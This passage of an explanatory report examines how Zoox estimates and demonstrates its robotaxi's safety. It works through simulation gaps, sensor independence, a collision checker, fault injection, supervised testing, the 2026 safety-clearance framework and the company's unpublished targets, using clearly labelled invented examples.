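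Engineers can also test a planner without generating perfect images. *Safety Analysis Framework*, a US patent, describes measuring the errors of one part of a system and then adding similar errors to simulated scenarios. If the real software misjudges a cyclist's position by up to a foot, for example, the planner in the simulator gets positions that are wrong by similar amounts. This directly tests how well the planner copes with bad information, and it takes little computing. But the errors have to be measured in the right conditions, because error rates from clear afternoons would be badly misleading for fog.

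Aicha Evans, Zoox's chief executive, told Masters of Scale (2026) that generative AI had made simulation "more capable", but she gave no measure of how much more accurate it had become. The best way to measure that is to rebuild real collisions and near misses in the simulator and check whether they end the same way. The gap between simulated and real driving is hardest to measure for the rarest crashes, the ones Zoox most needs simulation to predict.

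### Unrealistic road users

Smart agents can make a robotaxi look safer than it is if they avoid it better than real road users would. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a robotaxi's mistakes create 100 conflicts with other cars. If real drivers brake or swerve in time in 80 of them, there will be 20 collisions. If simulated drivers do so in 90, there will be only ten. The agents are very realistic, with a success rate only ten percentage points too high, but the estimated collision rate is half what it should be.

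A robotaxi's prediction software can train on recordings with little extra work, because engineers can rewind three seconds and compare the forecast with what actually happened. Levinson said Zoox could use the same data to shape its smart agents. That should make them more lifelike. But if both learn from the same data, the simulated drivers will tend to behave as the software predicts, and the simulator will hide the software's prediction errors.

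NHTSA's recall report on Zoox's April 2025 collision in Las Vegas describes an "inaccurately confident prediction" of what another car would do. If simulated cars had always edged out of driveways as the software predicted, no number of runs would have exposed the fault. Zoox has not said whether this is why it didn't find the fault in earlier tests.

### Situations that nobody modeled

Waymo's engineers have the same difficulty. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), Kusano, Beatty and colleagues write that hazardous situations could develop in a "potentially infinite number" of scenarios.

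Leaving a situation out of the crash-rate formula has the same effect as giving it a crash probability of zero, so omissions always make the estimate too optimistic. Suppose the two situations in the earlier example cause 0.45 crashes per million miles, and something nobody modeled causes one more per million miles. The true figure is then one crash every 690,000 miles, not the estimated one every 2.2 million.

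Fuzzing, a method from software security, makes random changes that can turn up problems engineers would not think to look for. Zoox's product security team applied it to the system that lets remote staff help the robotaxis. Conference Intel's *Evaluating Autonomous Vehicle Resilience* (2025), a summary of the team's conference talk, reports that the team made more than 50,000 altered versions of real driving scenarios. Some ended in simulated collisions because of a subtle bug in the prediction software. This is encouraging evidence that simulation can expose faults before a real crash does. But the method works by altering scenes that Zoox has already recorded, and it can't add thick smoke, for example, if the simulator has no way to represent it.

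Statisticians can roughly estimate how much is still missing with the Good-Turing method. Suppose engineers sort 1,000 near misses into types, and 20 types have occurred exactly once. About 2 percent of future near misses should then be of a type they have never seen. The estimate holds only if the robotaxi keeps driving in similar conditions, so engineers would have to recalculate it for each new city.

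### Levinson's reply: sensors that rarely fail together

Levinson argued in 2021 that the simulator doesn't have to be perfect, because cameras, radar and lidar are unlikely to fail together. If the simulator is wrong about how a camera sees a strange object, the radar or lidar should still detect that something is there. Zoox's sensor pods also include long-wave infrared sensors, which detect heat, according to Scale AI's *How Zoox Builds Autonomous Vehicles From the Wheels Up*.

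Suppose that two sensors each miss one object in 10,000. If their failures are independent, both will miss the same object once in 100 million (1/10,000 × 1/10,000). Independence would make this joint rate far easier to prove, because engineers could test each sensor separately. By the 3/*N* rule used for miles, each sensor would have to detect about 30,000 objects without a miss. Demonstrating the joint rate directly would take about 300 million objects.

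If something blinds both sensors at once for one object in a million, the joint failure rate rises to about one in a million. That is a hundred times higher, although the shared cause accounts for only 1 percent of each sensor's misses. A third sensor won't help if the same cause blinds that one too. Engineers would need about 3 million objects to rule out a shared cause this rare.

Levinson admitted that the sensors are "not completely independent". Zoox therefore has to use real data to measure how often they fail together. If engineers add errors to each simulated sensor separately, they are assuming the sensors fail independently, and the results will seem to confirm that assumption however many times they run the simulation.

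Smoke can block both a camera's view and a lidar's laser, so it could make both fail at once, but Zoox's smoke recall doesn't show that this happened. In the July 8, 2026 version of its recall report, published by NHTSA, Zoox named no sensor and left the space for the cause blank. It described the fix as a software update that improved the vehicle's "existing capability" to detect and respond to heavy smoke. That suggests the sensors were still collecting useful data and the software handled it badly.

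The May 2025 recall, for software that could lose track of a person lying beside the vehicle, is better evidence that having several kinds of sensor does not guarantee detection. NHTSA's report doesn't explain whether the sensors would miss the person or the software would discard what they detected. Either way, the vehicle could fail to register someone where a mistake could be deadly.

Levinson's argument is strongest for obstacles that one kind of sensor might miss. It does little to address the other objections to simulation, because better sensors can't correct a wrong exposure figure or make smart agents behave more like people.

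### The collision checker

Zoox's second safeguard is a separate program that checks the main system's planned path. The main software combines data from all the sensors early on, which Levinson said gets the most information out of them but could occasionally lead to a terrible mistake. The checker he described in 2021 uses simpler methods to find solid objects in the lidar and radar data. It couldn't drive smoothly by itself and usually doesn't intervene, but it reacts very fast and can run on more dependable hardware. The Next Web lists the checker's ability to veto a path among the unusual features of Zoox's framework.

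The checker is a strong defense against mistakes in the main software, but it is weaker against bad sensor data because it doesn't have its own sensors. Zoox's *Director Collision Avoidance System*, another job advertisement, describes a system that runs in parallel with the main AI and processes raw data from the vehicle's sensors.

Suppose the main system plans a dangerous path once every 100,000 miles and the checker stops 99 percent of those paths. One will get through every 10 million miles, so the checker makes the robotaxi 100 times safer. But if 5 percent of the dangerous paths result from sensor failures that also blind the checker, and it stops 99 percent of the rest, one will get through about every 1.7 million miles. In this invented case, the checker makes the robotaxi only about 17 times safer.

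The checker also has to act in time. A car traveling at 40 miles per hour needs roughly 75 feet to stop, even with hard braking on a dry road. If the main system wrongly predicts that another car will keep moving, the checker may detect no danger until the gap is already shorter than that. A more cautious checker would help but would also cause more needless hard braking, which contributed to the motorcycle collisions of 2024.

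## Closed-course tests, supervised driving and the decision to remove the safety driver

Zoox uses closed courses for scenes that are hard to simulate and rarely appear in recordings of real drives, according to the framework that CleanTechnica republished.

Passing a staged test many times is weak proof that failures are rare. If a robotaxi stops for a dummy 100 times out of 100, the 3/*N* rule excludes only failure rates above 3 percent. The measurements from those runs can be much more useful. Suppose the simulator predicts that the robotaxi will stop 12 feet from the dummy, but on the track it stops 8 feet away on average, typically varying by 2 feet from run to run. After 20 runs the engineers would know the average to within about a foot, which is precise enough to show that the simulator was too optimistic. They could correct it and run a million variations that no track could accommodate.

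Waymo (2020) described recreating scenes on its track that its cars had already completed in simulation, to check that the simulator was right. Nuro, another developer of driverless vehicles, rearranges its Las Vegas course when its fleet encounters a new problem. But staff can only stage hazards that someone has thought of, even when the hazard is as easy to produce as heavy smoke.

### Causing faults on purpose

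Engineers also need to know what the robotaxi does when part of it breaks. Levinson said in his 2021 talk for Scale AI that some part can always go wrong, so a developer has to make failures rare and make sure the vehicle still does something safe when they happen. Engineers usually test this with fault injection, which means deliberately causing a fault and watching how the vehicle responds.

Zoox tests how its system handles faults at two levels before it tests the vehicle itself on a closed course. Engineers first run the software on a computer and feed it a simulated fault, such as a sensor that stops sending data. They also connect the vehicle's real electronics to a simulator and disturb the signals. The vehicle should respond to some faults by continuing on a backup system and to others by stopping somewhere safe.

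Fault injection, which means making a part fail on purpose, can greatly reduce the driving needed to test a robotaxi. Suppose a steering controller fails once every 100,000 miles, and its backup fails to take over one time in 1,000. The robotaxi would then lose its steering about once in 100 million miles. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher would take about 300 million miles of road driving with no loss of steering. On a test bench, engineers could make the controller fail 3,000 times. If the backup took over every time, they could be 95 percent confident that the backup fails no more than once in 1,000.

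They would still need good data on how often the controller fails, and the faults they cause would have to resemble real ones. It is easy to detect a controller that stops sending data, but harder to detect one that keeps sending believable but wrong values. A backup that responds perfectly when the data stops may not detect the wrong values.

### The 2022 milestone

At Amazon's re:MARS conference in 2022, Levinson revealed that Zoox's robotaxi had driven "with no one inside, no chase vehicle, and no emergency stop", as GeekWire quoted him. A chase vehicle carries staff who follow a test car, and an emergency stop lets them halt it. The roads were private but open to pedestrians, cyclists, cars and trucks unconnected with Zoox, which made the test harder than one on a closed course, where staff control who is there.

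The test showed that the complete robotaxi could drive among members of the public without anyone ready to intervene. Removing the emergency stop button was good evidence that Zoox was confident in the vehicle but only indirect evidence of safety, because the vehicle would have driven the same way if staff had kept the button and never pressed it.

Levinson went further and said the vehicle "can operate in an unstructured environment at human-plus safety levels". GeekWire's report doesn't give the test's mileage, and supporting that claim would have taken many miles. At the rate in the RAND table, human drivers have a reported crash about once every 530,000 miles. A thousand miles without a collision would rule out only crash rates higher than one every 333 miles. Levinson's claim must have rested mostly on Zoox's calculations, with the drive as a check that nothing was badly wrong.

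He also said Zoox was "almost ready" to do the same on public roads, which was true of one short route. On February 11, 2023, the robotaxi began carrying employees between Zoox's two main buildings in Foster City, about a mile apart (Wessling, 2023, *Zoox gives first rides in purpose-built AVs*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles allowed this only after Zoox had completed testing on private and semi-private roads, according to Popular Science's *An autonomous EV with no steering wheel is hitting the road*. Starting with such a short route was sensible because engineers could study every junction on it.

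### Levinson's standard for removing the driver

In 2021 Levinson called the question of when a driverless car is safe enough "the million dollar question". He said it was perhaps the problem he had spent the most time on over the previous three or four years. His answer was that Zoox had to meet two conditions.

The first part was good engineering practice, borrowed from industries such as carmaking, aviation and medical robotics. Engineers write down what each component must do, then show that it does. For electronics in cars, they follow ISO 26262, an international standard for preventing dangerous malfunctions. Levinson thought these methods were necessary but incomplete, because their inventors had rarely had to deal with unpredictable surroundings. He pointed out that people who launch a rocket don't have to steer it around 33 other rockets.

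Levinson said a company could follow every best practice and still end up with a vehicle less safe than a human driver. So Zoox also estimated how many miles the system would drive between collisions, between injuries and between fatalities. It made these estimates for "literally every single version of our software", on particular hardware and in a particular operational design domain. Levinson suspected that some companies "almost don't want to know the answer". Zoox would not put the vehicles on public roads without a driver until the numbers were good enough.

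This standard is better than either part alone, because a developer can follow good practice without learning that its vehicle crashes too often, and an otherwise good crash estimate can be worthless if it leaves out a wiring fault. It is also stricter than waiting for test drives to go well. Levinson told GeekWire in 2021 that a developer can't just run some experiments, decide that "it seems pretty good" and see what happens in the real world.

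He described the same task in a conversation with Maya Ajmera, the president of Society for Science, on June 25, 2025. He said the biggest technical challenge had been building a safety case with quantitative arguments that the robotaxi would drive more safely than a human in the same environment. Zoox had to make the vehicle that safe and also "prove that it's that safe", in the wording published by CEOInterviews. According to Vargas's *Society alum revving towards future autonomous vehicles*, the recording is on the charity's YouTube channel.

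The size of the required advantage is less clear. In 2021 Levinson wanted the robotaxi to be "meaningfully" and "significantly" safer than humans. By mid-2025 the internal bar for avoiding collisions was "many, many times better than humans", according to CEOInterviews' profile of him. Zoox's 2026 framework again uses "significantly safer". A 30 percent reduction in collisions might count as significant, but it would not make the robotaxi many times better than humans.

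### The framework of August 2026

Zoox calls its final decision "safety clearance". Before any safety-relevant change to its software, hardware or fleet operations, the company updates its safety case and checks the predicted miles per collision, per injury and per fatality (CIF) against its targets. The injury figure includes minor injuries, and all three figures cover harm to anyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles.

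CIF combines the risks from the driving software, the vehicle and operations. The last of these includes mistakes by the remote staff who advise the robotaxi, and faults in their tools. Miles per event can't simply be added together, so the calculation has to add rates. Here is an invented example for injuries:

| Source of risk | Miles per injury | Injuries per million miles |
|---|---:|---:|
| Driving software | 4 million | 0.25 |
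| Vehicle | 20 million | 0.05 |
| Operations | 20 million | 0.05 |
| Total | 2.9 million | 0.35 |

Perfect hardware would improve the total only to 3.3 million miles, because most of the risk comes from the software. Adding up the risks also prevents three separate teams from each passing their own test while the vehicle as a whole fails.

Most of this matches Levinson's account from 2021. Zoox still estimates the same three events for each version, ties the estimate to particular hardware and roads, and also requires good engineering practice. The framework adds detail about the human benchmark, remote staff and rare emergencies. Levinson said in 2021 that there was "more nuance" than he had shared, so some of these details may already have existed then but not been public.

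Zoox adjusts the human benchmark for the speeds of the roads its robotaxis use, which can change the standard a great deal. For example, human drivers might cause 1.5 injuries per million miles on slow city streets and 0.5 on faster roads. If 30 percent of all driving is on slow streets, the average is 0.8. But a robotaxi that drives 90 percent of its miles on slow streets should be held to a benchmark of 1.4. If it caused one injury per million miles, it would look worse than the average driver but be safer than people driving on the same mix of roads.

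Adjusting for speed is sensible but incomplete. The Las Vegas Strip at midnight and a suburban road at noon can have the same speed limit but very different numbers of pedestrians and drunk drivers. If the benchmark is wrong by 40 percent, a robotaxi that seems 30 percent safer than human drivers could be more dangerous than they are.

### When a good average isn't enough

Zoox admits that CIF can't cover rare emergencies properly. A robotaxi might fail every time in a situation that occurs once in 50 million miles, where an ordinary driver would usually save a child's life. Those failures would add only 0.02 collisions per million miles, raising an estimated rate of 0.45 to 0.47, and the robotaxi would probably still pass.

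Zoox keeps a separate set of simulated emergencies, many involving pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. The robotaxi must do at least as well in them as "nominal human drivers". This is one of the best parts of the framework, because a low average risk can't make up for failing these tests. Their difficulty depends on the attention and reaction time Zoox assumes for a nominal driver, which its article doesn't specify.

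The safety researcher Philip Koopman has argued for this sort of approach more generally. In *What’s Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?* (2025), he prefers requiring a system to satisfy many separate constraints over minimizing one measure of risk. In his essay *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he calls a reduction in total harm only a starting point.

An example supports him. Suppose human drivers would injure 10 pedestrians and 90 people in vehicles over some distance, while robotaxis would injure 20 of each. Total injuries would fall by 60 percent, but pedestrian injuries would double. CIF would show a large improvement because it includes all injuries. Zoox's emergency tests and its limits on near misses and traffic violations might reveal the problem, but a separate target for pedestrian injuries would reveal it more directly.

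### The argument over a steering wheel

Levinson told the HumanX conference in March 2025 that "a lot of really good engineers" had wanted the robotaxi to have a steering wheel and pedals until Zoox could show that a safety driver rarely needed to take over. He compared the idea to a "comfort blanket", PYMNTS reported. Zoox decided against it, partly to set itself apart from companies that call their cars autonomous when they still need a human driver.

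The engineers had a good case for controls, which would have let Zoox test the actual robotaxi, with its own brakes, steering and sensor positions, in ordinary traffic before trusting it to drive alone. But those tests could not have proved that it was safe enough. If 20 robotaxis had each driven 50,000 supervised miles, they would have covered 1 million miles, fewer than the 1.6 million crash-free miles needed to show that they matched the human rate of reported crashes. Takeovers are also difficult to interpret, because engineers have to work out what would have happened if the safety driver had waited.

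Levinson was therefore right that a steering wheel couldn't have proved the robotaxi safe, but calling it a "comfort blanket" understates what the engineers would have learned from having one. Qi Hommes was more direct about the consequence of leaving it out, telling Axios that Zoox "had to go with" an analytical method. Levinson had favored that method for years, but by then the vehicle's design also required it.

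Levinson argued for designing the whole vehicle because Zoox's engineers could then inspect everything in it. A company that modifies another manufacturer's car has to treat parts of it as a black box and hope the manufacturer got them right. He said in 2021 that changing those parts could take years, while Zoox's teams could make and test a change in days, weeks or at worst months. This is a real advantage for finding faults in brakes and electronics, but it helps much less in predicting what a cyclist will do.

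### Testing one vehicle and deploying another

After the simulations and track tests, Zoox drives new software on public roads in test cars, with people monitoring it, before approving it for driverless use. The test cars are converted Toyota Highlander Hybrids, according to Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025), so the last supervised check happens in a different vehicle from the one that will carry passengers.

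The Highlanders have the same self-driving software and hardware as the robotaxis, the Arizona Daily Star reported when the robotaxi first reached public roads. If a Highlander misreads a traffic light or predicts a pedestrian's path badly, the robotaxi probably will too. But the robotaxi has four-wheel steering, a very different body and no hood to block its sensors' view. If its brakes respond 0.2 seconds later than a Highlander's, it will travel about 12 feet farther at 40 miles per hour before it starts to slow down.

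Zoox can measure that delay on a closed course and put the right figure into its simulator, but it can't recreate how strangers behave around a boxy, driverless vehicle. Pedestrians may hesitate or step out to take a picture, which they won't do for a Highlander with a person in the driver's seat. The 2022 private-road test was useful partly because it exposed the real vehicle to people who didn't work for Zoox.

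The hard-braking problem of 2024 shows how difficult it is to apply evidence from one vehicle to the other. Zoox told NHTSA that neither of the two faults it had identified in its test cars had occurred on the robotaxis. That is weak reassurance if the robotaxis had driven far less. If they had covered a twentieth of the test cars' miles and the fault was equally common in both vehicles, two events in the test cars would imply an expected 0.1 events in the robotaxis, and a 90 percent chance of seeing none. Zoox sensibly put temporary precautions in place for the driverless fleet as well, despite its clean record, and lifted the last of them only after updating the software in November 2024.

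The final supervised drive has the same statistical limits as any other road test. Zoox's framework article doesn't give the drive's length. Driving 10,000 miles without a serious mistake would rule out serious mistakes more frequent than about one every 3,300 miles. Such a drive is a good way to catch a release that is obviously worse than the last one, but it can't confirm a prediction about injuries. Zoox's later recalls show that dangerous software could still pass its checks.

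### An open method with hidden numbers

Levinson said in 2021 that Zoox had not "yet" shared its safety bars. Five years later the company has published the method but, as The Next Web complained, not the exact target or the fleet's current score. The missing target matters because "significantly safer" could describe very different vehicles. At the human injury rate in the RAND table, 100 million miles would lead to 77 reported injuries. A robotaxi 20 percent safer than people would cause about 62, and one 80 percent safer about 15.

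Because the target is secret, outsiders also can't check whether Zoox has kept to it. If a release fell short, the company could lower the target and truthfully announce that the release had passed. There is no evidence that Zoox has done this, but publishing the target before the test would remove the suspicion.

Zoox has disagreed with its regulator before after certifying its own vehicle. In June 2022 it declared that the robotaxi met federal equipment standards, but a government inspection found "multiple noncompliances", according to InsideEVs. Zoox maintained that it had acted in good faith on a reasonable reading of the rules, while acknowledging NHTSA's view that they required equipment such as hand and foot controls, windshield wipers and mirrors. NHTSA closed the investigation when it granted an earlier exemption. The dispute was about equipment rather than driving, but it shows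 why published standards matter. NHTSA could read the same rules as Zoox and reach a different conclusion, which nobody outside the company can do with an unpublished target.

Koopman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that Zoox's strategy was to "get on the road and ask forgiveness later". That describes the certification dispute fairly but is harsh on the rollout, because Zoox spent more than two and a half years moving from a mile-long employee route to public rides.

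There is still a strong case for publishing the method, because it lets outsiders make specific criticisms that they couldn't make of a bare assurance that the robotaxi was safe. They can now see that Zoox adjusts its benchmark for road speed and does its last supervised check in Highlanders, and they can object to both. But two companies could follow this framework with different assumptions about exposure and get very different scores for the same vehicle, so outsiders need the score, its margin of error and the main assumptions behind it to judge the result.

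Waymo also decides for itself when its cars are ready, but it has published the criteria it uses before deployment (Waymo, 2025), and outsiders can compare its crashes with its mileage afterward. ConsumerAffairs' *Zoox opens San Francisco robotaxi service* argued that Zoox needs similar openness about crashes, takeovers and insurance claims. Because Zoox has fewer miles to report, its predictions matter more, which is a good reason to publish them.

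Zoox's chief executive, Aicha Evans, said in August 2026 that autonomous vehicles need regulation (Moriarty, 2026). The July exemption already gives NHTSA some control over how Zoox expands. It runs until July 31, 2028, and the agency will issue "Operational Authorizations" that can widen as the technology matures (NHTSA, 2026). The agency can also change the conditions in response to how the vehicles behave (Carrier Management, 2026). Before each expansion, NHTSA could ask Zoox for its target, its current CIF and the assumptions behind them. It could also have independent engineers check the calculation, even if Zoox wanted to keep the details from competitors.
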